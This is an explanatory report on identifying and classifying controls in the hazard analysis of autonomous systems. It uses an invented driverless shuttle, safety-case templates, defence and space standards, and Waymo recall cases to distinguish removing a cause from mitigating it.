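# Identifying controls in the hazard analysis of autonomous systems: removing causes, managing them, and checking that none was missed

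## Hazards, causes and controls in a safety argument

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which the makers of a system work out how it could hurt people, what could cause that and what they could do to prevent it. Engineers developed the practice on machines operated by people, such as aircraft, cars and factory equipment. They now also apply it to autonomous systems, meaning driverless vehicles, mobile robots and drones that make decisions without a human directing them. In many industries the makers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The hazard analysis supplies the hazards, their causes and the controls for this argument. Controls are measures that could remove a cause or manage it.

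### From cause to accident

In the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for work on robots and autonomous systems, a hazard is a system condition that can lead to an accident through normal events, without any further failure. An accident is an unintended event, or a sequence of them, that leads to harm. A cause is anything that brings about the hazard.

The example from here on is an invented driverless passenger shuttle that runs along town streets with footpaths beside the road and carries no attendant. Its cameras estimate the distance to the footpath, a long-range sensor detects objects ahead, a detector trained by machine learning finds pedestrians in the camera images, and a stored map gives the line of the kerb. The hazard is that the shuttle fails to keep clear of people at the roadside. This hazard has five listed causes.

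| Label | Cause | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Low sun blinds the cameras | Outside condition that exceeds what a sensor can handle |
| C2 | The long-range sensor fails | Component failure |
| C3 | The camera detector misses a partly hidden pedestrian | Performance limit of a learned component |
| C4 | The map shows an old kerb line | Outdated information about the street |
| C5 | The brakes are worn | Mechanical wear |

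C1 is based on a published example. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York method for building safety cases, describes a shuttle whose cameras work poorly when strong sunlight arrives at an acute angle to the road. The vehicle may then drive too close to the footpath. Suppose the sun shines into the cameras late on a winter afternoon, which is the cause. The shuttle misjudges its distance from the footpath and runs along the kerb with too little room, which is the hazard. A man waiting to cross steps up to the edge and the shuttle hits him, which is the accident. If the footpath had been empty, the hazard would still have been present, but the shuttle would have passed without harming anyone. If the man had jumped back in time, the event would have been an incident, which the University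 of York glossary defines as an event that seriously erodes the safety margin but stops short of an accident. The same glossary defines risk as the product of severity and probability.

The five causes are of different kinds, which the usual definition allows. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety case templates from the consultancy Adelard, count as causes the internal failure of a part, logical problems such as software errors, and external problems such as weather or the loss of wider infrastructure. They also include failures within expected tolerances, such as C3. A detector that finds nine in ten pedestrians misses one in ten even when it performs exactly as its makers measured, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts will not find this cause.

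Terms vary between authors. Hawkins and colleagues call the camera problem a "hazardous failure", and they list hazardous scenarios instead of hazards. Each scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For the shuttle, one scenario would be that it is following its route, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and it keeps its line and speed. They treat a false belief the shuttle has about the street as a possible cause, not as part of the scenario.

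### The analysis, the log and the case

British defence practice separates hazard identification, which lists hazards and accidents, from hazard analysis, which studies them in detail, though engineers often do the two together. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), both address the question "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how could they happen?" Bloomfield and colleagues use "hazard analysis" more widely, to cover identifying accidents, hazards and causes, assessing risk, and looking for possible controls. The term has that wider sense here.

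A team of people who know the system's design, operation and maintenance analyses it with several techniques, because one is rarely enough. A common one is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which the team applies a fixed set of guidewords to each element of the design and asks what each word could mean there. Hawkins and colleagues apply the guidewords to a perception component. "Less" becomes fewer objects detected than are present, "part of" becomes an object only partly detected, and "other than" becomes an object mistaken for something else. A team applying "less" to the shuttle's camera detector would identify C3. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts a checklist as the sole method only for standard installations whose hazards have already been studied in detail elsewhere. It also warns that a project without a systematic analysis can become falsely confident.

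The results go into a hazard log. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), this record starts at the beginning of a project and is updated continually throughout the system's life. It also holds accidents, controls and the reasons for accepting a risk, so some people find the name misleading. One hazard can lead to several accidents and one accident can follow from several hazards, so the log has to link them to each other and to their controls. It must also distinguish controls already in place from those the project is only considering or planning. Each agreed control has an owner, such as the main contractor for a design change or the user for an operating procedure. No entry is deleted. A hazard that no longer applies is marked as closed and stays in the log with the justification, so that an auditor can see who decided what, and when.

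The safety case argues from the decisions recorded in the log. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. A top claim such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe" is too vague for any test result to support or refute directly, so the writer breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until each of the smallest can rest on a particular piece of evidence. At each step, an argument explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. A gap in the hazard analysis weakens every claim that depends on it, however good the test results elsewhere in the case.

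### When there is no operator

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that repeatedly senses its surroundings, forms an understanding of them, decides what to do and acts. In an ordinary vehicle, the driver does the understanding and deciding. The driver also fills in details that nobody wrote down, which people do well. When a machine makes the decisions instead, the designers have to account for those details, which they find hard to specify.

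The effect differs between two classes of hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues use "physical" for hazards such as dangerous materials, slips in the rain and lightning strikes, and "functional" for hazards in what the system does, such as working from an incomplete sensor picture or misclassifying a waypoint. The classes overlap. A cold surface is a physical hazard, but cold can also slow a computer and so disturb a function. They expect that physical hazards may have fewer occasions to arise when no operator is on board, although maintenance crews still have to handle the machine. This expectation rests on reasoning, not accident counts, and it fits the equipment carrier and surveillance drone they had in mind better than a shuttle, where passengers still climb wet steps and there is no longer a driver to help anyone who falls.

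Functional hazards are harder to deal with in autonomous systems. A driver with the sun in her eyes slows down or gives the kerb more room, whether or not an engineer recorded low sun in a hazard log. Hawkins and colleagues note that conventional systems often depend on an operator to handle situations nobody anticipated, so an autonomous system has to handle them safely itself. According to McDermid and colleagues, conventional failures such as lost communication or lost propulsion are also harder to manage when no people are present.

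A functional hazard can start with a wrong perception or a wrong decision. To find both, Hawkins and colleagues tabulate the real state of the world against what the system believes, then consider each option open to the system. A robot that continues at full speed towards an object in its path will collide with it, whether or not the robot has detected the object. In their medical example, an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but leaves the infusion rate unchanged. False detections can also be hazardous, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist may be hit from behind.

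Under this scheme, C1 to C4 all damage the shuttle's picture of the street. With C5, the shuttle detects the pedestrian and decides to brake but stops too late, so only the action fails. The list contains no case where the shuttle has a sound picture but makes a bad decision, and analysts would have to look for one in a real analysis.

McDermid and colleagues hold that established principles, including the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, and that autonomy adds its own hazards to the conventional ones. The shuttle's brakes need analysis as much as its detector does.

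### Six claims about a hazard analysis

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science and technology laboratory, and the structure follows defence practice. British military safety cases often have three parts: the safety requirements, the demonstration that the design meets them, and the demonstration that the system stays safe in service. The hazard analysis template supports the first part, because requirements that overlook a hazard are incomplete. It serves for both the preliminary study, which the UK Ministry of Defence wants as early as possible in a project, and the fuller analysis that continues through the system's life. The templates assume that vehicles have only passive defences, and do not cover the ethics or legality of autonomous weapons.

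The template has six claims, three about the analysis's inputs and three about its outputs. Each claim has its own kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, for the makers to answer or accept.

| Claim | What the makers must show | Typical evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH1.1 | The criteria for judging risk are adequate | Approved risk matrices covering the different groups affected | People may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system |
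| CH1.2 | The analysis process is appropriate | Verified checklists, provenance of the methods, justification of simulation tools | Simulation tools may be unreliable |
| CH1.3 | Suitably qualified and experienced people did the work | Background, qualifications, training | Such people are hard to find |
| CH1.4 | The analysis identifies all relevant scenarios | Review minutes, simulation results, incident reports, study of the operating domain | Hazards may vary with the place of deployment |
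| CH1.5 | The analysis identifies all credible causes | Review minutes, simulation results, incident reports, cause and consequence analysis | Causes may be difficult to identify |
| CH1.6 | The analysis identifies all potential controls | Lists of potential controls with a review of feasibility, simulations of their effect, feedback from service | There may be no feasible control |

The claims are worded to suit almost any machine, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, but they are difficult to meet for an autonomous one. In CH1.1, for example, a risk matrix combines the likelihood of an outcome with its severity, and "remote" might mean a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ over a year. A machine-learning team instead measures quantities such as the share of objects that a detector classifies correctly. Converting one figure into the other requires judging which errors are dangerous. If the shuttle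 mistakes a lamp-post for a pedestrian, it may brake unnecessarily, but mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp-post could kill someone. Severity is also hard to rate, because defence matrices treat people involved with a system differently from the general public, and without an operator it is unclear who counts as involved.

For CH1.2, a checklist developed for crewed vehicles may need adapting, and an off-the-shelf simulator may not have been designed for safety work. For CH1.3, the team needs end users, safety engineers, and specialists in the type of machine learning the system uses.

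The output claims are harder to establish, because there is no complete list of scenarios, causes or controls to compare the results against. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to demonstrate for a qualitative analysis, and ask the makers to show that they used all reasonable means to achieve it. The argument therefore depends largely on the method and the people, which CH1.2 and CH1.3 cover. The word "credible" in CH1.5 makes the task somewhat easier, since a team may leave out very unusual events if it justifies doing so. By February 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues had taken the templates to workshops with defence and outside experts, and the next step was to apply them to a specific vehicle.

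This report covers the last claim, CH1.6, which is that the analysts have found every measure that could remove a cause of harm, or detect and manage it. Deciding which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and so belong in the system, is a separate step. CH1.6 depends on the claim before it. If nobody had listed the old kerb line (C4) as a cause, the analysts could have searched thoroughly for controls against sun, sensor faults, missed pedestrians and worn brakes without asking how the shuttle learns that a kerb has moved.

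## What counts as a control

A team that has listed the old kerb line (C4) can now look for controls against it. In claim CH1.6, Bloomfield and colleagues define a control as either the removal of a cause, which they call ideal, or a design or operational mitigation "to detect and manage a cause".

C4 illustrates removal and both kinds of mitigation. The makers can remove the cause by redesigning the shuttle to find the kerb with its sensors alone. The stored map may still go out of date, but an old kerb line can no longer contribute to the hazard. A design mitigation keeps the map in use and builds a safeguard into the vehicle, such as software that compares the stored kerb with the kerb in the camera images and slows the shuttle when they disagree. An operational mitigation relies on people and procedures while the shuttle is in service. For example, staff could check the route each morning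 and suspend the service on any street where builders have moved the kerb.

A mitigation has to manage the cause as well as detect it. If the software only logged the disagreement for engineers to read at the end of the week, the shuttle would keep navigating by the old kerb line.

Removing the driver turns some operational mitigations into design mitigations. On an ordinary bus, an instruction to slow down in low sun is an operational mitigation. Nobody on the shuttle can follow that instruction, so software has to slow the vehicle, which is a design mitigation that engineers must specify and test. Remote monitoring would still be an operational mitigation, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it would probably need trained staff and might not work in every situation.

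### Other definitions

The US military uses a broader term, "mitigation measure". The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines it as an action that eliminates a hazard or, where that is impossible, makes the resulting accident less severe or less likely. The standard separately defines a "causal factor" as a mechanism that triggers a hazard, but its definition of a mitigation measure does not mention causal factors, so a measure can act on the hazard and its risk by any route.

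European space projects follow ECSS's *Hazard analysis* (2008), a standard from the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. It distinguishes elimination, minimisation and control. Elimination removes a hazard, minimisation replaces it with a milder one of the same type, such as a less toxic substance, and control prevents or interrupts the events that lead to harm. In the standard's example of a driver on an icy road in poor weather, delaying the journey eliminates the hazard and gritting the road minimises it. Driving slowly, fitting snow chains and fitting an airbag are all controls. Driving slowly acts on the cause, a rapid change of direction. Snow chains make that change less likely to lead to loss of control, and the airbag makes loss of control less likely to kill the driver.

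ECSS classes measures that prevent a cause from occurring as hazard control rather than elimination, and lists them first among the controls. What Bloomfield and colleagues call removal of a cause is therefore a form of control in ECSS. The two also distinguish hazards from causes differently. Poor weather is the hazard in the ECSS example, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues treat weather as a cause. An ECSS analyst might well record low sun as a hazard, and would then say that keeping the shuttle in its depot while the sun is low eliminates it. In the terms of CH1.6, the same decision removes C1 but not the hazard, because the shuttle can still fail to keep clear of people for four other reasons.

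Hawkins and colleagues attach mitigations to hazardous failures. These mitigations include design changes, limits on how and where the system operates, and additional safety requirements. The makers may also argue that the existing design copes with a failure, for instance through redundancy, if they record the justification. The scheme does not distinguish between removing a cause and managing it. A safety requirement, such as "The shuttle shall keep one metre from the footpath in low sun", specifies a result and becomes a measure only when an engineer designs something that achieves it. A team that combines SACE with CH1.6 should list that design feature as the control, alongside the requirement it meets.

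Other engineers draw a bow-tie diagram, with causes, or "threats", on the left, an undesired "top event" in the middle, its consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) equates the top event with the hazard and the barriers with mitigations. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, uses "barrier" and "control" interchangeably, and divides them into prevention before the top event and recovery after it. A control on the left may prevent either the threat or the top event, so removal and mitigation in the sense of CH1.6 both fit there. Measures that only lessen the harm fit on the right.

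The difference between removing and managing a cause can be expressed in numbers. In *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for estimating an autonomous system's risk while it runs, each threat has an expected frequency, and each barrier has a probability of stopping a threat that depends on the state of the system and its surroundings. In the simplest case, a threat occurs *r* times a year and a single barrier stops it with probability *p*, so the top event occurs *r*(1 − *p*) times a year. Removing the cause makes *r* zero, while managing it leaves *r* unchanged and relies on *p*, which may be lower in fog than on a clear day.

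| Source | Term | What the measure acts on | Does the term cover removing a cause? | Does it cover lessening the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Control | A cause | Yes, as the ideal | Not in the definition |
| Department of Defense | Mitigation measure | A hazard and its risk | Yes, if an accident becomes less likely | Yes |
| ECSS | Hazard control | The events from cause to consequence | Yes, but eliminating a hazard is separate | Yes |
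| Hawkins and colleagues | Mitigation | A hazardous failure | Yes, without a separate category | The list is open |
| CAA | Barrier or control | A threat, the top event or its consequences | Yes | Yes, under recovery |

### Control actions and wider controls

The term "control action" has a different meaning from "control" in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that treats safety as a matter of controlling a system's behaviour. It means a command from a controller to the process it controls. The *STPA Handbook* uses the automatic brakes of an aircraft as an example. A control unit commands the brakes, the wheels slow down, and sensors report the wheel speed to the unit. The unit can cause a hazard by failing to send the command on landing, sending it during a normal take-off, sending it too late or stopping it too soon. The shuttle's command to brake is also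 a control action, whether or not it improves safety.

In STPA, the closest equivalent to a control in the sense of CH1.6 is the means of meeting a "constraint", a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard or limit the loss. One constraint in the handbook is that if two aircraft come too close, the violation must be detected and measures taken to prevent a collision. The constraint does not specify the equipment, because choosing it early can cause a team to overlook better solutions.

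In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) also uses the plain word "controls", and uses it very broadly. She sorts the safety controls at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014, into physical design, operational, management and government controls. The plant's protective devices worked as designed. One shut automatically to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, but this also kept gas from escaping while the pressure rose. Tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with the chemical used to warm the reactor, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. A check for such changes would have been a management control.

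A control of this kind fits CH1.6 if the team reads "operational" broadly. For example, the shuttle's operator could arrange for the town council to report roadworks before builders move a kerb. This would act on C4 even though it happens in an office, days before the shuttle reaches the street. A team that thinks only of what staff do while the vehicle is moving could easily miss it.

### A removed cause and a remaining hazard

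The *STPA Handbook* says analysts often confuse hazards with their causes, for example by listing "brake failure" as a hazard. It advises them to describe the condition of the whole system instead of naming a component. The mistake affects controls as well. If the shuttle's makers had recorded "worn brakes" as a hazard, fitting new brakes would appear to eliminate it, but the shuttle could still run too close to people because of C1 to C4, and the new brakes would start to wear on their first day.

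The Department of Defense guards against this kind of overstatement by letting a project rate a hazard's probability as "Eliminated" only when the hazard is no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never justify that rating. Cameras that the sun cannot blind would not justify it for the shuttle either, because four other causes of the hazard would remain. Moving the route to a track that pedestrians cannot enter would justify it, because there would be nobody at the roadside to keep clear of.

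A control labelled "Elimination" does not always remove a cause. A CAA bow-tie template for flight crews misunderstanding air traffic control instructions gives that label to the controller's use of standard phrases. It labels the controller's check of the crew's readback "Prevention". Standard phrases are a procedure, and a tired pilot can still mishear one. "Elimination" here seems to mean that the control acts on the misunderstanding itself, not that misunderstandings can no longer happen. A safety case that counted every "Elimination" control as a removal would overstate how many causes had been removed.

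The definition in CH1.6 also has a gap, because it ties controls to causes. Suppose the makers fit the shuttle with a soft front that reduces injuries in a collision. The soft front does not prevent, detect or manage any of the five causes, so a strict reading of CH1.6 excludes it. The Department of Defense would class it as a mitigation measure, and ECSS would class it as a hazard control, like the airbag. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that some controls may not relate directly to a cause. But nothing prompts a team working through causes C1 to C5 to think of a soft front, so the team needs somewhere to record such measures against the hazard itself.

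### Five measures for the shuttle

| Measure | Main cause addressed | Class under CH1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the cameras with a type that low sun cannot blind | C1 | Removal |
| Add a second type of sensor to measure the distance to the footpath | C1 | Design mitigation |
| Retrain the detector with more images of partly hidden pedestrians | C3 | Design mitigation, loosely |
| Lower the speed limit | C2, if the limit applies only after a sensor failure | Design mitigation; a permanent limit fits poorly |
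| Employ a remote supervisor | C2 | Operational mitigation |

Replacing the cameras counts as removing C1 only if the makers can show that the new type works at every angle and brightness of sun in the operating domain, the conditions in which the shuttle is designed to drive itself. A camera that can handle only somewhat stronger sun makes C1 rarer but doesn't remove it, so C1 stays on the list.

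A second type of sensor does not stop the sun from blinding the cameras, but it gives the shuttle another way to measure its distance from the footpath. Hawkins and colleagues propose the same kind of measure for an office robot that may fail to detect translucent walls. C1 still matters whenever the second sensor is also out of action. Even if the makers stopped using the cameras to measure distance, C1 would remain a cause, because the pedestrian detector uses the same camera images. A claim that a cause has been removed must therefore account for every path from that cause to the hazard.

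Retraining fits the definition badly. After retraining, the detector might miss one partly hidden pedestrian in twenty instead of one in ten, but retraining does not detect or manage the misses that remain. It resembles the use of more reliable components, which Bloomfield and colleagues give as an example of a control that may not relate directly to a cause. Analysts can reasonably list retraining as a design mitigation if they record that it makes misses rarer and that some other control has to deal with the rest.

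"Lower the speed limit" can describe two measures. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors switches to a low maximum speed, at which its short-range sensors are enough, and takes its passengers to a safe place. This measure detects and manages C2. The other measure, a permanent limit, involves no detection, but it gives the shuttle more time to stop for a pedestrian it has noticed late and makes any collision less severe. The Department of Defense's definition covers both of these effects, while CH1.6 has no obvious place for the reduction in severity.

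A remote supervisor could stop the shuttle when a failed sensor triggers an alarm. C3 is much harder to manage this way because the software raises no alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian. The supervisor would have to notice the person on a screen and react within seconds.

### Stating the level

The class of a measure also depends on how much of the system the team is looking at. Hawkins and colleagues divide a design into tiers. In their example of an autonomous car, the highest tier is the whole vehicle, the next contains the sensing, control and actuation subsystems, and the one below that contains components such as the cameras. Each tier can have its own causes.

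In an invented example, the shuttle misjudges its distance from the footpath 25 times in a winter, 20 times because of low sun and five times because of an old kerb line. Fitting cameras that the sun cannot blind reduces the total to five. This change is removal at the camera tier, because the cameras no longer go blind, but mitigation at the vehicle tier, because the shuttle still misjudges its distance, though less often.

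If the makers instead keep the old cameras and add a second sensor that supplies a good distance in 95 per cent of the low-sun cases, the total falls to six, which is almost the same benefit. Rather than showing that low sun cannot blind the new cameras anywhere in the operating domain, they must then show that the second sensor reaches 95 per cent and continues to do so in service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* treats the integrity of a barrier in this way, as a design target or a verification goal, depending on the stage of development.

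The wording of a cause can also change whether a control counts as removing the cause or managing it. If the team had written "the sensing subsystem relies on cameras alone for distance" instead of "low sun blinds the cameras", the second sensor would count as removing the cause, even though the sun would blind the cameras as often as before.

To avoid the confusion, the team can name the cause each control addresses and the tier at which they have worded it, then move up one tier at a time and check whether the effect can still occur by any route. Wherever it can, the control is a mitigation at that tier, and the hazard log should record both classifications. For the new cameras, the entry would read: "Low sun blinds the cameras: removed at the camera tier. Shuttle misjudges its distance from the footpath: less frequent, still possible through C4. Shuttle fails to keep clear of people: still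 possible through C2, C3, C4 and C5."

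## Removing a cause by design

Once a hazard log marks a cause as removed, nobody has a reason to look for further controls against it, so the makers need a strict test before they use the label. The Department of Defense's safety standard provides one in its probability level "Eliminated", which applies only when a hazard is no longer present. The next level, "Improbable", covers accidents so unlikely that a project can assume it will never see one, with a probability generally below one in a million. In the standard's risk matrix, a potentially fatal accident rated "Improbable" still carries a medium risk that a designated authority has to accept before the system goes near people, while one rated "Eliminated" carries no risk to accept.

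The standard applies the rating to hazards and their accidents, but a team can apply the same test to a single cause by asking whether it could still occur, or still contribute to the hazard, anywhere in the operating domain. If it could, even very rarely, it has not been removed. Training and warnings can never justify the rating for a hazard, and they can't justify it for a cause either. For example, having staff check the shuttle's map every morning may be a good control against an old kerb line (C4), but it doesn't remove the cause, because staff can forget. The standard also requires evidence from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that each measure is in place and works. For a removal, analysis and inspection matter most, because a cause that doesn't occur during a test could still occur at another time.

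### A different component or physical principle

Of the shuttle's causes, low sun (C1) is the best candidate for removal. The makers could fit cameras that tolerate direct sunlight, or measure the distance to the footpath by radar, which sends out its own radio signal and so does not depend on daylight.

The makers can test new cameras against the whole range of sunlight on the route, because that range has limits. The date, the time and the direction of the street determine where the sun is relative to the cameras, so engineers can calculate every angle at which it could shine into them. Sunlight at street level also has a known maximum brightness, so the engineers can aim a lamp brighter than that at the cameras from each of those angles, and from the angles at which wet roads and shop windows reflect the sun, and check the distance estimates. Dirt and scratches scatter light, so the engineers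 should repeat the test with lenses in the worst condition that the maintenance rules allow. If the distance estimates stay accurate and the cameras give the pedestrian detector pictures as clear in low sun as under cloud, the makers can mark C1 as removed, and any pedestrians the detector still misses belong under C3.

The new component will also have limits. The sun does not affect radar, but a low kerb reflects little of its signal. Hawkins and colleagues require the makers to repeat the failure analysis whenever they change the design to mitigate a failure. Bloomfield and colleagues list "Controls introduce new failures" among their defeaters and suggest reviewing every control for secondary failures. Without that review, the team could remove one cause and introduce another that is not on its list.

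A better component of the same kind rarely removes a cause. A more reliable long-range sensor fails less often (C2), and harder brake pads wear more slowly (C5). Braking with the electric motor comes closer to removing brake wear, since no surfaces rub together, but the shuttle would still need friction brakes to hold it on a hill and to take over when the battery is too full to absorb more energy. Worn brakes would so contribute to the hazard less often but stay on the list of causes.

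### Deleting the function

If the makers redesign the shuttle to find the kerb with its sensors alone, then before they mark C4 as removed they have to show that no part of the software still uses the stored line. The path planner may have stopped reading it while the software that chooses where to pull in for passengers still does. Engineers can search the code for every use, then load a map with the kerb in the wrong place and confirm that the shuttle drives exactly as before.

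Deleting the stored line also makes the shuttle depend more on its cameras. If the cameras were the only other source for the kerb's position, low sun would be more dangerous than it was with the map, so the makers should deal with C1 first.

Often a function that causes a hazard is also useful, and the makers want to keep it. In December 2025 the US robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, some of which had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then driven on while they were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software included features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no such trouble until a release in August 2025 changed how the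 software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way and moved it on.

Deleting the features would have removed this cause, but the cars might then have blocked buses. Waymo instead kept the features and gave staying still for a school bus with active signals priority over clearing the way. The new priority can help only when the software recognises the bus and its signals. An inspection of the features before August 2025 might have found nothing wrong, because the problem came from their combination with a later change. When engineers remove a cause from software, their analysis therefore covers only the version they examined, and each new release needs another check.

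### Changing the surroundings

Some driverless systems have run safely for years because their designers controlled the surroundings. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical measures restrict people's access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. They report that such railways have good safety records. Because pedestrians and other obstacles should not be on a closed track, the train has much less need to tell them apart.

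McDermid and colleagues call these environments controlled only "to an extent". This qualification matters for the hazard log because a person can climb a fence or fall from an open platform. To claim that nobody can reach the track, the makers would have to account for its whole length, including stations, crossings and maintenance gates. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the barriers, because a hole in the fence would bring the cause back.

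The shuttle runs on public streets, so its makers would need the town council's help to change them. Partly hidden pedestrians (C3) are often behind parked cars. A parking ban near crossings would reduce their number, but it relies on drivers obeying a sign, so C3 could not be classed as "Eliminated". Bollards would physically keep cars out of those spaces, but a child could still be partly hidden by a bin, a delivery trolley or another pedestrian. Removing C3 entirely would require a track closed to pedestrians.

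### Excluding conditions from the operating domain

When makers cannot change the surroundings, they can permanently keep the system out of those it handles badly. This removes a cause only if the system cannot enter the excluded surroundings. Makers can show this more easily for places than for weather, because a vehicle has to drive into a place, whereas weather can change around it.

Designers can remove a cause by restricting where a system operates, as Waymo did with freeways. In a June 2026 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, NHTSA acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo driving systems because a car could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo planned a software update to detect and avoid the zones, and restricted freeway driving in the meantime. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction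 zone, even if its software misinterprets cones and barriers.

By the autumn Waymo's cars were on freeways again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo withdrew freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall, for which it had no final remedy by the end of November. The incidents are evidence against the planned software only if Waymo had installed it before they happened. Either way, the restriction had removed the cause only while it lasted. A hazard log should record that dependence, with an entry such as "removed while freeways are outside the operating domain", so that anyone who lifts the restriction has to reopen the cause.

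Even limiting where a vehicle drives itself can fail to exclude a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that can drive itself only on motorways, but an accident closes the lanes and traffic has to move onto a minor road. A police diversion could have the same effect on the shuttle.

A system may not detect that the weather has taken it outside its domain. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a flash flood covers the road too suddenly for a vehicle to anticipate or avoid it. In another, a farm robot may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot detect exactly when it crosses the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that perfect recognition of the boundary is impossible, so designers have to use approximations. A car that cannot measure rainfall directly might rely on the sensor that controls its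 windscreen wipers, provided that the wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the car's limit.

Designers can also leave a margin. Hawkins and colleagues give the case of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but works to a single limit of 12 km/h. The gap between the steady-wind limit and the working limit has to satisfy a simple condition:

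true limit − working limit ≥ sensor error + (fastest rate of change × time to detect and respond)

Suppose the drone's wind sensor can read 1 km/h too low and the wind can rise by 0.1 km/h every second. That leaves 2 km/h of the 3 km/h margin for the rise, so the drone has 20 seconds to notice the wind and land. If the wind can rise twice as fast, the drone has 10 seconds. The drone is safe only if it measures the wind and acts in time, so this exclusion is a form of detecting and managing, and the hazard log should classify it that way. In a flash flood, conditions can change so fast that no useful margin is wide enough.

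Waymo met this problem on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet flooding on higher-speed roads. It applied these limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles while it worked on a final remedy.

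In May a sudden storm left an empty Waymo car in deep water in Atlanta. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports the company's explanation that the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. Waymo told a local newspaper, AJC (2026), that official alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main, which an exclusion based on weather would not cover.

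The cars cannot rely on their own sensors alone to avoid floodwater. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explains that water can scatter the light from a car's lasers and that the cars struggle to judge a puddle's depth. A passenger told the station that her Waymo got out of one pool of water and drove into another a few minutes later.

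The most reliable way to exclude flooding as a cause is to keep the vehicles off the road. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service only after several cars had stopped at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Days later, it paused service ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing in advance removes the cause for storms that forecasters see coming, but it stops the whole service and does nothing about a burst water main on a dry day.

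Low sun is easier to exclude because engineers can predict it to the minute. Suppose the sun can blind the cameras from 15:10 on one December day, and a trip takes 25 minutes. A last departure at 14:45 leaves no time for delays, while one at 14:15 leaves half an hour. To mark C1 as removed, the makers must show that no shuttle can be moving on the route after 15:10, however long the delay. An instruction to the depot staff would not be enough, but a software lock that stops the shuttle at a set time might be, if the makers can also show that a wrong clock or calendar cannot defeat it.

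### Why retraining does not remove an error

C3 is harder to remove than C1 because it arises in a learned component. The detector is a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's average error on labelled images. McDermid and colleagues point out that the objectives of such a system "are not directly defined", since it learns the task from examples. Engineers therefore don't write a rule for cases such as a child whose lower body is hidden by a parked car.

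A requirement to detect a child can rarely be traced to one part of a neural network, because the weights that help to detect her also help to detect adults, cyclists and lamp-posts. In ordinary software, an engineer might find a line that discards every object shorter than 80 centimetres, delete it and prove by inspection that it has gone. A network seldom contains anything so easy to find, and an engineer cannot tell from reading its weights whether it can still make a particular error.

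Retraining changes many weights at once, so it can reduce one kind of miss and increase another. In the invented results below, the shuttle's makers retrain the detector with more images of people behind parked cars.

| What hides the pedestrian | Test images | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 600 | 80 | 15 |
| Bus shelter | 300 | 15 | 25 |
| Another pedestrian | 100 | 5 | 10 |
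| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The overall miss rate falls from one in ten to one in twenty, but the detector now misses twice as many people standing behind someone else. On a street with many bus shelters and no parked cars, the retrained shuttle would be more dangerous than the old one.

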